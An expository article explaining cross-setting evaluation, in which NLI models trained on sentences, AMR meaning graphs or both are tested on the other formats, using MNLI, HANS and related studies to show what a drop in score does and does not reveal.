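# Cross-setting evaluation: testing models trained on one input format against others to see which information they use

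## Text, meaning graphs and the question of what a model uses

Cross-setting evaluation is a method for finding out which part of its input a trained machine-learning model uses. Researchers train separate models on different forms, or settings, of the same material, test each model on settings it was not trained on, and compare the scores. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) used the name in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* for an experiment with three settings: English sentences, graphs of their meaning, and both together.

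Cross-setting evaluation tests which information a model uses, which ordinary testing does not. Suppose a model receives a sentence and a graph of its meaning, and answers 84 out of 100 questions correctly. It could get that score by using both inputs, only the sentence, or only the graph. People usually add a graph in the hope that the model will respond more to meaning and less to wording, but the score measures only how many answers are right, not how the model reaches them.

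### Natural language inference, MNLI and HANS

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Min and colleagues give the premise "Serious athletes introduced the secretaries" and the hypothesis "Athletes introduced the secretaries". If the premise is true, the hypothesis must be too, so the right label is entailment. The label would be contradiction for the hypothesis "Nobody introduced the secretaries" and neutral for "The secretaries were pleased", which the premise leaves open.

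Much of the work on this task uses the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten kinds of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and the report of the 9/11 Commission. For each premise, a paid annotator wrote one hypothesis that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. The three labels are therefore about equally common, and a model that guesses scores around 33%. Four more annotators labeled each development and test pair, and the majority decided the final label. Individual labels matched the majority 88.7% of the time, so the right answer for some pairs is a matter of opinion.

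The terms "matched" and "mismatched" can cause confusion because they have two meanings. Williams and colleagues call a test pair "matched" if its genre also occurs in the training data and "mismatched" if it does not. In cross-setting evaluation, the terms describe whether the input format is the same in training and testing. Testing a text model on text from an unfamiliar genre is therefore still a matched evaluation in this second sense.

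By 2019 several models did well on MNLI, but McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that they did so without performing the task. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model can label this pair correctly by working out who paid whom, or by answering entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the second method still gives entailment, which is now wrong. This method is the lexical overlap shortcut. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't a good reason for it.

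McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), on which the overlap rule fails half the time. It also covers two narrower versions of the rule, one for hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise and one for hypotheses that are a complete grammatical unit within it. For each of the three rules, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose vocabulary that kept the sentences plausible, because a model could judge a sentence like "the book read the student" from plausibility alone. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in many of its pairs. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge.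 When a model trained on three labels is tested on HANS, its neutral and contradiction answers both count as non-entailment.

HANS is split evenly between its two labels, so a model that answers "entailment" to everything scores exactly 50%, with every answer right on one half of the test and every answer wrong on the other. Random guessing also averages 50%, and only the separate scores for each label distinguish the two.

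The original results are old, but they show why the test exists. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was the strongest of the four models and scored about 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it was nearly always right where the shortcuts work and far below chance where they fail, with 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS, and a group of 95 crowdworkers averaged 76%. The crowdworkers' mistakes were split about equally between the two labels, so the difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain why the models' errors fell mostly on one label. Later models do better. In Min and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o reached 82% from the sentences alone, with no training on the task.

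### Abstract Meaning Representation

If the trouble is that models respond to wording, one remedy is to supply a representation with much of the wording taken out. Abstract Meaning Representation, or AMR, is a graph of who does what to whom in a sentence. The nodes are concepts and the labelled arrows between them are relations. For the sentence "The boy wants the girl to believe him" the graph looks like this:

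```
            want-01
           /       \
        ARG0       ARG1
         /           \
        v             v
      boy <--ARG1-- believe-01
                      |
                     ARG0
                      |
                      v
                     girl
```

The same graph in PENMAN notation, the usual way of typing an AMR, is:

```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (b / boy)
   :ARG1 (b2 / believe-01
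            :ARG0 (g / girl)
            :ARG1 b))
```

Each bracket opens a node. The letter before the slash names the node, and the word after it is the concept. The number in "want-01" identifies one sense of the verb in PropBank, a catalogue of English predicates and their roles. For this sense, ARG0 is whoever wants and ARG1 is what they want. The boy has two roles, since he does the wanting and is also the one to be believed. This is called re-entrancy. In the drawing, two arrows meet at his node, and in PENMAN the letter "b" appears a second time.

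AMR looks well suited to the judge and actor example. Active and passive sentences with the same meaning get the same graph, so "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge" share a graph in which the actor is the payer. In the graph for "The actor was paid by the judge", the payer is the judge, a difference that the overlap shortcut misses. But the two graphs contain the same concepts, so a model could still apply an overlap rule to them. Min and colleagues raise that possibility themselves.

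The abstraction also loses distinctions, which *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (Mansouri, 2025) lists. "John eats" and "John is eating" share a graph, and so do "cat" and "cats". An ambiguous sentence such as "John saw the man with a telescope" gets a graph for only one of its readings. Some of these losses affect inference. "The boy ate the apple" does not entail "The boy will eat the apple", but AMR omits tense, so the two sentences have the same graph and no model could tell them apart from the graphs alone. AMR does keep negation, as a relation named "polarity". It also gives different graphs to some sentences that mean the same thing, such as "He was absent" and "He was not present".

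### Where the graphs come from

Researchers rarely draw graphs by hand for a dataset as large as MNLI. An annotator needs roughly ten minutes per sentence, according to *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (Yuen, Chan and Mishra, 2026), so annotating MNLI would take tens of thousands of hours. Researchers instead use a parser, a program that converts a sentence into its AMR. Min and colleagues used one built by further training the language model BART on AMR 3.0, a collection of 59,255 English sentences with graphs made by human annotators.

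A parser produces the meaning graph from the text, so a model that receives both gets the sentence and that parser's analysis of it, mistakes included, but no independent evidence about what the sentence means.

A parser's mistakes are harder to count than the usual scores suggest. The standard measure, Smatch, breaks the parser's graph and the human one into small statements ("the chaser is node a", "node a is a dog") and computes how far the two sets overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Mansouri's example, three of the five statements match between the graphs of "The dog chased the ball" and "The canine chased the toy", which gives 0.6. Strong parsers now score about 0.84 on the AMR 3.0 test sentences, slightly above the 0.83 that Yuen and colleagues take as the level of agreement between human annotators. General-purpose language models can come close after further training on AMR. A small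 Llama model scored 0.804 in *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing* (Ho, 2025). Prompting alone does much worse, and GPT-4o scored no more than 0.60 in *GPT makes a poor AMR parser* (Li and Fowlie, 2025).

Smatch gives every small statement equal weight, though, even when some matter far more than others. In an example from Yuen and colleagues, a strong parser attached the verb "leave" to the teacher when it was the student who left. The rest of the graph was good, but that one misplaced arrow changed who did what. Their repair system, which uses a language model to look for errors of this kind, found something to fix in about 6% of the AMR 3.0 test sentences and 31% of a collection of deliberately difficult ones. Neither rate carries over directly to HANS, whose sentences are short but often oddly built. Still, errors about who did what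 are the worst kind to have in HANS, because the correct label for many of its pairs depends only on that.

### How a model takes in a graph

BERT is a general language model, first trained on a large body of text to fill in missing words. Fine-tuning adapts it to one task. The training program gives the model a premise and a hypothesis, the model returns a probability for each of the three labels, and the program adjusts the model's weights to make the correct label slightly more probable. The program repeats this for every pair in the training set, and in this case goes through the whole set three times. (In prompting, the user describes the task in words and the weights stay the same.) Fine-tuning rewards correct labels regardless of how the model reaches them.

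BERT expects a string of text, and the easiest way to give it a graph is to write the graph as one. A linearised graph is the PENMAN notation with the line breaks taken out:

```
(w / want-01 :ARG0 (b / boy) :ARG1 (b2 / believe-01 :ARG0 (g / girl) :ARG1 b))
```

A program can rebuild the graph from this string as long as the node names are kept, but a language model may not be able to use it. Only the brackets show the nesting, and the model has to connect the last "b" with a "b" near the start to find out whom the girl should believe. Ho lists re-entrancy and loss of information among the known difficulties of linearising. The order of the branches is also partly arbitrary, so one graph can be written as many different strings. Mansouri cites work by Hoyle and colleagues in which models that learned to generate text from one fixed ordering generalised poorly.

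The alternative is a graph encoder, a neural network that works on the nodes and arrows directly. Each node starts with a list of numbers that represents its concept. At each layer, the network updates a node's numbers using those of its neighbours, so after a layer or two the numbers for "believe-01" also carry information about the girl and the boy. The model then joins the result to BERT's representation of the text. This keeps the graph's structure explicit, so the model doesn't have to match repeated node names in a string.

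Min and colleagues tried both routes, and neither raised accuracy on MNLI or HANS above the text-only model's. Their cross-setting tests cover only the linearised version. Others have put linearised graphs into the prompts of larger models, and *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?* (Raut, Zhu and Pacheco, 2025) reports mixed benefit.

### Why a high score leaves the question open

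Researchers normally test machine learning models on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training set but is not used in training. This reveals whether a model has memorised its training examples, but not whether it relies on a shortcut, because the pattern behind the shortcut also appears in the held-out data.

The counts for MNLI make this concrete. McCoy and colleagues searched the training set for pairs where the overlap rule applies and found 2,158 that support it and 261 that contradict it. Where the rule applies, then, it is right 89% of the time. And the training set has 392,702 pairs, so a model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Training gives the model very little reason to drop the rule, and a held-out score would barely register that it had not. (Some 133 of the exceptions also have a negation in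 the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a second crude rule could take care of those.)

Testing on new subject matter does little to expose the shortcuts either. ESIM, an older model, scored 72.3% on MNLI genres it had trained on and 72.1% on genres it had not. The same type of model scored close to zero on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail. Annotators wrote the hypotheses in much the same way for all ten genres, and McCoy and colleagues conjecture that this way of collecting data makes exceptions to the shortcuts rare.

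McCoy and colleagues' most informative comparison is between two versions of BERT. One was trained on MNLI alone and scored 84.1% on the MNLI test set, while the other was also trained on 30,000 new pairs made from the HANS templates and scored 84.4%. On HANS, the first failed badly on examples where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, and the second did very well. Part of that success may come from familiarity with the templates, since results were mixed when McCoy and colleagues kept some templates out of training. Even so, two models that behave very differently scored only 0.3 points apart on the held-out MNLI test.

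A model that receives text and graphs together presents the same difficulty. In every held-out pair, a parser produced the graphs from the sentences themselves, so the two inputs will usually point to the same label. A model that relies on the text, one that relies on the graphs and one that combines them can therefore agree on many pairs. Testing on more pairs of the same kind would only make the score more precise. Distinguishing the three models requires removing or changing one of the inputs.

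## How the method works: training in one format and testing in the others

Cross-setting evaluation tests which information a model uses by removing an input. For meaning graphs, the settings are the text alone (T), the graph alone (G) and both together (TG). The scores go into a train-by-test grid, which has one row for each training setting and one column for each test setting. A[i,j] is the score of a model trained in setting i and tested in setting j. For example, A[TG,T] is the score of the combined model, trained on both text and graph, when it receives only the text.

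### What each cell measures

| | Test on T | Test on G | Test on TG |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Train on T** | A[T,T]: how well a model can do from text alone | A[T,G]: researchers often omit this cell | A[T,TG]: whether an unfamiliar graph disturbs a text model |
| **Train on G** | A[G,T]: researchers often omit this cell | A[G,G]: how well a model can do from graphs alone | A[G,TG]: whether unfamiliar text disturbs a graph model |
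| **Train on TG** | A[TG,T]: how well the combined model copes without the graph | A[TG,G]: how well it copes without the text | A[TG,TG]: how well a model can do from both |

The diagonal holds the matched evaluations, in which a model is tested on the same format it was trained on. A high A[T,T] means that the text is enough to do the task, but the combined model may still not use the text, since it had other input to learn from.

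A[T,TG] is the score of a model trained on text and tested on text with a graph string beside it. The model hasn't learned what a graph means, but it still receives all the text, so any fall in its score is due to the unfamiliar material and not to lost information. The size of the fall gives a rough idea of how easily unfamiliar input disrupts this kind of model.

Min and colleagues left A[T,G] and A[G,T] empty and kept only the pairings they considered "reasonable". A text model hasn't been trained on role labels or node names, so a low score on graphs would be expected and would show nothing about how the model uses text. A high score would also be hard to interpret. The linearised graph of "The actor paid the judge" still contains "actor", "pay" and "judge", and a text model could apply its overlap shortcut to those words. If the graph goes through a separate encoder, A[T,G] can't be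 measured, because a text model has no component that accepts a graph.

The same layout works for other kinds of input. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) uses arrows from training images to test images. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses text and pictures, and its main experiments cover only three cells, the equivalents of A[TG,TG], A[T,T] and A[TG,T].

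### Running the comparison

The scores are comparable only if the format is all that varies, so every model should use the same training and test examples. If the parser fails on a sentence, the pair containing it has to be removed from all three settings, including text alone. Otherwise, the text model will be tested on a slightly different set of examples.

The architecture should also stay the same. Sui and colleagues' text-only model keeps the part that processes pictures but gives it a blank input in both training and testing. This model has the same overall structure as the combined model, so a difference between their scores can't come from one network being larger.

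Training budgets are harder to equalise. Min and colleagues went through the training set three times in every setting, but they note that more than ten passes improves HANS scores in all settings, so a model with extra training could look more robust for that reason alone. An equal budget may still favour text, because BERT was pretrained on a great deal of English and presumably very little PENMAN notation. One compromise is to set the same maximum amount of training for every model and keep the version that does best on a development set, as Sui and colleagues did. Researchers also need to check what their program cuts off, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and two long sentences plus their graphs can exceed that.

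Each model then needs several training runs with different seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and it determines things like the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Scores on MNLI all fell between 83.6% and 84.8%, but scores on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Matched scores can also vary a lot, especially on some smaller tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 across five seeds on COPA, a test of causal reasoning. That is a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points, so a two-point difference between single runs may come from the seeds alone.

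Repeated runs matter most for mismatched cells. Sui and colleagues tested 27 combinations of model and dataset with three runs each, and in all 27 the mismatched score varied more between runs than either matched score. This is expected because training pushes every run towards the same answers on the kind of input it uses, but nothing does this for other kinds of input.

Results can vary more than a set of fine-tuning runs shows, even a large set, if every run starts from the same copy of BERT. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combined 43 pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds each, and the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalised. Few research groups can afford to pretrain a language model many times, so most published error bars on grids like these are probably too narrow.

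Researchers also have to decide what, if anything, replaces the missing input. With a linearised graph, they can delete the string and the marker that introduces it, keep the marker and leave the field blank, or insert a placeholder, such as the same dummy graph for every example. They should state which they did. *Buffer replay enhances the robustness of multimodal learning under missing-modality* (2025), for instance, specifies an empty string for missing text, an all-ones image for a missing picture and a row of zeros for missing sound.

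The choice of what to substitute for a missing input can decide the result. *Malformer* (2026) describes a malware detector that takes text, graph, image and audio versions of a program. Replacing the image with all zeros or all ones heavily skewed the detector's predictions. When the researchers instead set the output of the image-processing part to zero, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, which they attribute to the detector having seen similar zeros in training. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) hid medical test results from a model that predicts dementia and filled the gaps in five different ways. A standard method for dividing up the credit for a prediction assigned 12% to 23% of it to tests the model had never received, and none of the five fillers reduced that share to zero.

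An advantage of Sui and colleagues' blank input is that A[T,T] and A[TG,T] measure two models on identical inputs, because their text-only model trains with the same blank that the combined model receives in testing.

Finally, each score has to be compared with a reference point. One option is the score expected from random guessing, but where one label is more common than the others, a model can beat that score by always choosing the most common label. The reference point also depends on the measure. Sui and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. On a test split evenly between "yes" and "no" cases, a model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of about 67%, because it finds every true "yes" case.

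Min and colleagues also report the share of HANS examples that each model labels as entailment. This share is worth reporting for every mismatched cell, because a model given unfamiliar input may give nearly every example the same label. Its accuracy then mostly reflects the mix of labels in the test.

### Splitting a drop in score

The obvious way to find out whether the combined model uses the graph is to take the graph away and see how far the score falls. That drop is A[TG,TG] − A[TG,T]. Subtracting and adding A[T,T], the score of the model trained on text alone, splits it into two parts:

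```
A[TG,TG] − A[TG,T]
    =  A[TG,TG] − A[T,T] + A[T,T] − A[TG,T]
    = (A[TG,TG] − A[T,T]) + (A[T,T] − A[TG,T])

drop = retraining gain + mismatch loss
```

The retraining gain is how much the combined model, given both inputs, outperforms a model trained and tested on text alone. It therefore measures how much performance drops when the graph is removed from both training and testing. The mismatch loss is how much worse the combined model does than the text-only model when both receive only text. The identity is arithmetic and holds for any measure of performance. Swapping T and G gives the version for removing the text.

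Some of Sui and colleagues' results, which use pictures instead of graphs, show that a drop in score can divide in very different ways. Their datasets include SNLI-VE, where the model judges whether a sentence follows from a picture, Hateful Memes, and IU-XRay, which pairs chest X-rays with radiology reports. All figures are in F1 points.

| Dataset and model | Both inputs | Text-only model | Combined model, no picture | Drop | Retraining gain | Mismatch loss |
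|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-VE, cross-attention | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 | 20.29 | 4.79 | 15.50 |
| Hateful Memes, cross-attention | 68.82 | 68.41 | 57.63 | 11.19 | 0.41 | 10.78 |
| IU-XRay, concatenation | 86.41 | 81.94 | 80.70 | 5.71 | 4.47 | 1.24 |

(In the cross-attention models the text and picture representations influence each other before the model combines them. Concatenation just puts them side by side.)

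On Hateful Memes, a model that can learn from the picture gains less than half a point from it, but the combined model loses 11 points when the picture is removed. The drop alone would therefore overstate how much the pictures matter to the task. Averaged over all 27 combinations, the drop is 4.74 points, of which about 1.4 are retraining gain and 3.3 are mismatch loss.

The SNLI-VE result also shows why the reference point matters. Sui and colleagues removed the neutral examples, which leaves the rest split almost equally between two labels. If F1 refers to the "yes" label, as it usually does with two labels, then 66.35 is about what the model would get by answering "yes" to everything. The text-only model scores 81.85 from the same sentences.

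Without the text, the same cross-attention model falls 22.16 points on SNLI-VE, to 64.48. This drop is nearly equal to the one from removing the picture, but the two have very different parts, so they don't show that the model depends about equally on sentences and pictures. The drop from removing the picture consists of 4.79 points of retraining gain and 15.50 of mismatch loss, while the drop from removing the text consists of 17.90 and 4.26. The mismatch loss of 4.26 should be interpreted with care, because the picture-only model scored just 68.74, which left the combined model little room to do worse.

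Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, derive the same identity for changes of subject matter. In their example, a model scores 90 on the kind of text it was trained on and 75 on another kind. If a model trained on the second kind would score 80 there, ten of the 15 lost points come from the second kind being harder and five from the transfer. They examined more than 14,000 such shifts and found that a harder test could often explain a large drop.

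Either part can be negative. *MultiModal Action Conditioned Video Generation* (2025) reports that removing an input only at test time did less harm than training without it. The mismatch loss was therefore negative, apparently because training on all the inputs made the model better even when one was missing. The researchers attribute this to how their network combines inputs, which lets one partly substitute for another.

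### Why the mismatch loss is ambiguous

The mismatch loss could mean that the combined model relies on the graph, so that its answers change when the graph's content changes. The model may have learned to take from the graph something that a text-only model learns to take from the sentence, and it can't recover that information when the graph is missing. But the loss could also arise in a model that ignores the graph's content. The graph field was full in every training example, so an empty one may disrupt the model's answers. Either cause would lower A[TG,T] and leave the other two scores unchanged.

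The gap between two models' scores can be large even when no visual information is missing. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, with Vicuna, the text-only model inside it. On multiple-choice exam questions that involve no picture, Vicuna scored 53.87% and LLaVA 39.77%. Missing visual information can't explain any of this 14-point gap, but some of the gap may come from language ability that LLaVA lost during its training on pictures.

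Their other test is more telling. LLaVA answered 88.29% of a set of picture questions correctly, and 72.30% when it got a written description in place of the picture. Kim and colleagues then had an image generator draw a new picture from the description, and the score with that picture was 84.36%. The generator never saw the original, so its picture can't contain facts about it that the description lacked. Most of the 16-point drop therefore came from the change of format. (Remedies for such unfamiliarity usually involve changing the filler or training with gaps.)

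Statisticians call this problem extrapolation. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) discusses the common practice of shuffling one column of a dataset to see how much worse a trained model's predictions get. If the columns include sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces records of pregnant men, and the model has to make predictions about cases that never occurred in training. In a simulation where only one of two closely correlated inputs affected the outcome, this method still made the irrelevant one look important. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeat the warning in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*.

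Hooker and Mentch's alternatives include training a new model without the input, which is how the retraining gain is measured. This avoids testing a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on, but the result no longer describes the original model. When two inputs contain overlapping information, the new model compensates for losing one by using the other, so both can look unimportant. Meaning graphs are an extreme case because a parser produces them from the sentences. The retraining gain could be zero even if the combined model based all its answers on the graph.

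### Two models with the same scores

In an invented example, each test item has a sentence and a correct graph of it, and the model must say whether the actor was the one who paid. Half the answers are "yes". Either input is enough to answer correctly, but one label in ten is wrong at random, so no model can be expected to score above 90%. A model trained only on text scores 90%, and so does one trained only on graphs.

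Suppose one combined model, A, uses only the text, but its answers become worthless when the graph field is missing. Another combined model, B, uses only the graph. Let t be +1 if the actor pays in the sentence, −1 if someone else pays, and 0 if there is no sentence. Let g be defined the same way for the graph. Each model computes a total and answers "yes" if it is above zero and "no" if it is below. If the total is exactly zero, the model picks one of the two answers at random, with equal probability.

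```
Model A:  t + 5f − 5     (f = 1 if anything fills the graph field, 0 if it is empty)
Model B:  g
```

The graph field is always full in training, so the two fives in Model A cancel out and no training example would correct them. When the field is empty, Model A's total is −4 or −6, so it answers "no" to everything and scores the same as guessing on this test. Model B has nothing to read, so it guesses at random.

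Both models score 90% on TG and 50% on T. They give the same answer to every TG item, so comparing those answers one by one wouldn't tell the models apart. For both, the retraining gain is 90 − 90 = 0 and the mismatch loss is 90 − 50 = 40. The 40-point loss is entirely confusion in A and entirely reliance in B.

Real networks are messier, but they may also prefer one of two redundant inputs. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes image networks trained on data in which two features, such as shape and colour, each predicted the label perfectly. One of the two was always much easier to recover from the trained network's internal values than the other. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites cases where a model relied on a less predictive feature over a more predictive one because the less predictive feature had a simpler relationship to the label.

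A low score in the G column doesn't prove that a model ignores the graph. With the graph alone, Model A has no text to read and gets 50%, while Model B gets 90%. But suppose B's total were g + 5h − 5, where h is 1 if there is any text and 0 if the text field is empty. B would then answer "no" to everything in the G column and also score 50%, even though it still uses the graph when text is present. A Model C that uses both inputs and answers "yes" only if t + g is greater than 1 would also fail whenever either input is missing.

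| Model | TG | T | G | Text with a placeholder graph | Text with another example's graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads text, upset by an empty graph field | 90 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| B: reads the graph | 90 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| B, also upset by an empty text field | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C: needs both | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |

The G column can also fail to distinguish A from B because A does too well. A linearised graph usually lists the payer before the recipient, so a text reader with the rule "whoever comes first is the payer" could apply it to the graph string and score 90%. Its row would then match B's exactly. A[TG,G] measures what a model can do with only a graph, which may differ from what it does when it also has the sentence.

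The placeholder column distinguishes A from the rest. A dummy graph that is the same for every example contains no information about any of them, so if adding it restores the score, the model had lost those points because the missing graph confused it. A score that stays low with every placeholder leaves the question open, because every placeholder may be unfamiliar to a real network.

The last column is a swap test, in which each sentence is paired with the graph from another random example. Model A is unaffected, both versions of B follow the wrong graph, and C is partly misled. Sui and colleagues did something similar on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Their combined model scored 50.79% with the right pictures, 38.94% with none and 39.85% with the pictures shuffled. The picture field was still filled in the shuffled test, so an empty field can't explain that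 drop, and the model evidently responds to what the pictures show. The shuffled result doesn't show that the whole drop without pictures comes from reliance on them, because wrong pictures can also lower the score by misleading the model, which missing pictures can't do.

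## The entailment experiment: models trained on text, graphs or both

Adding graphs to BERT's input improved neither its MNLI score nor its HANS score, so Min and colleagues ran cross-setting tests to find out what the text and the graphs each contributed. These tests fill about a page of an appendix. In the most striking result, which the appendix barely discusses, a model trained on sentences lost nearly half its accuracy when graphs were added beside the same sentences.

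### The models and their training

Every model started from BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two original sizes, and went through the MNLI training set three times. It chose a label using the numbers that BERT's final layer computes for a marker at the start of the input. There were four input conditions:

- the text alone
- the text followed by the linearised graphs
- the text plus the output of a graph encoder
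- the linearised graphs alone

Min and colleagues trained ten models with different seeds in each condition and reported the averages but not the spread between runs. They chose their parser for ease of use, although more accurate ones existed. They checked a small sample of its graphs by hand and found the HANS graphs generally acceptable, probably because HANS sentences are short and simple. MNLI sentences are longer and more complex.

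They measured MNLI scores on the development set whose genres also occur in the training data (9,815 pairs), because the test labels are not public. They report 297,000 training pairs, while McCoy and colleagues counted 392,702, and the paper does not explain the difference. The discrepancy would affect the comparison only if the four kinds of model had trained on different pairs.

### Matched scores

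| Input in training and testing | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Text + linearised graphs | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Text + graph encoder | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Linearised graphs | 0.74 | 0.51 |

BERT can learn a good deal of the task from graphs alone. But a model that already has the sentences gains nothing on MNLI from the graphs, whichever way it receives them. In *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026) also find no consistent benefit from fine-tuning much larger models with graphs.

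The models behave very differently on HANS, but their accuracy doesn't show this because all four scores are within three points of 0.50, the level expected from guessing.

Half the pairs in HANS are entailment and half are non-entailment, so the share of pairs that a model labels as entailment limits its accuracy. A model that gave every pair that label would score 0.50. A model that gives it to 97% of pairs must score between 0.47, if the other 3% are all really entailment, and 0.53, if they are all non-entailment.

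The same arithmetic recovers the accuracy on each half of the test. If A is the overall accuracy and p is the share of pairs labelled entailment, then:

```
accuracy on entailed pairs      =  A + p − 0.5
accuracy on non-entailed pairs  =  A − p + 0.5
```

Both formulas also hold for averages over seeds. The last two columns below come from applying them to Min and colleagues' figures, and could be off by a point because the published accuracies are rounded.

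| Model | Labelled entailment | Accuracy on all pairs | On entailed pairs | On non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 94.7% | 52% | 97% | 7% |
| Text + linearised graphs | 13.4% | 47% | 10% | 84% |
| Text + graph encoder | 13.1% | 49% | 12% | 86% |
| Linearised graphs | 98.3% | 51% | 99% | 3% |

(The sentence that reports the two middle rates has lost its verb. It gives 86.6% and 86.9%, and these must be shares of non-entailment, because the grid further down has the first model labelling 13% of pairs as entailment.)

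The text model and the graph model both behave as the lexical overlap shortcut predicts, while models with both inputs label nearly every pair as non-entailed. Min and colleagues describe this as graphs "overriding various shallow heuristics", which is true only in the sense that the models stopped answering "entailment". They didn't get better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. The model with linearised graphs gave the entailment label to about 16% of the non-entailed pairs and only 10% of the entailed ones, so its few "entailment" answers were wrong more often than right.

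The text model and the model with linearised graphs are one point apart on MNLI, yet their predictions must differ on at least 81% of HANS pairs on average. A retraining gain of about zero can therefore accompany a very large change in behaviour. The version with the graph encoder also shifts towards non-entailment, and longer input and repeated brackets can't explain that shift because its BERT receives no graph notation.

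### How much HANS results vary between seeds

Min and colleagues don't report how much their results varied between runs. The best guide is a set of 100 BERT runs from 2019, in which McCoy and colleagues used the same model size and number of training passes and trained on text alone. Nearly all the variation in those runs was in one of the six HANS categories, the non-entailed pairs that test the lexical overlap rule.

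| HANS category | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, entailed | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Unbroken stretch, entailed | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Complete unit, entailed | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lexical overlap, non-entailed | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Unbroken stretch, non-entailed | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Complete unit, non-entailed | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

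Even within the variable category, some failures were consistent across runs. No run got more than 4% right on passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", paired with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers". On sentences like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", where the hypothesis rearranges the nouns, scores ranged from 4% to 76%.

These figures imply a standard deviation of two to three points for the overall HANS score, so an average over ten runs should be accurate to within about two points. The five-point gap between the text model and the model with linearised graphs is therefore probably real, provided that models with graphs vary no more than text models do. The one-point gap between the text model and the graph model could easily be due to chance. Seeds are also unlikely to explain why Min and colleagues' text models scored 0.52 when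 the older runs averaged 0.57. Min and colleagues mention newer hardware and software as possible causes of small changes.

The difference in label rates is far too large to be due to random seeds. Even a run that combined the most extreme score from every category in the table would have labelled about 82% of HANS pairs as entailment, while the models with both inputs averaged 13%.

An average can also hide two distinct kinds of run. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, in which they fell into two groups. One group used grammar with some success on the lexical overlap pairs, while the other treated sentences roughly as bags of words. The two groups' weights lay in separate regions of low error. If Min and colleagues' runs split similarly, an average label rate such as 0.25 might not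 describe any of them.

All ten runs also started from the same copy of BERT, but the pretraining seed can affect results too. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, 278 small models that differed only in their pretraining seed scored between 7% and 50% on an unfamiliar kind of geometry problem after fine-tuning.

### The two grids

From here on, "both" means text with linearised graphs. The first grid gives accuracy on MNLI.

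| MNLI accuracy | Test on text | Test on both | Test on graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Train on text** | 0.84 | 0.47 | |
| **Train on both** | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| **Train on graphs** | | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The second gives the share of HANS pairs that each model labelled as entailment. The right share would be 0.50.

| HANS pairs labelled entailment | Test on text | Test on both | Test on graphs |
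|---|---|---|---|
| **Train on text** | 0.96 | 0.97 | |
| **Train on both** | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| **Train on graphs** | | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Some figures elsewhere in the paper conflict with these. The main text gives the graph model's MNLI accuracy as 84%, but two tables give 0.74, and the argument that graphs are harder to use than text depends on the lower number. One appendix reports that the graph model predicts non-entailment for about 98% of HANS, but the grid and the main text both report entailment. The text model's rate is 94.7% in one place and 0.96 in another. The first two errors are plainly slips. All three discrepancies remain in the version published in November 2025, but none changes the overall pattern.

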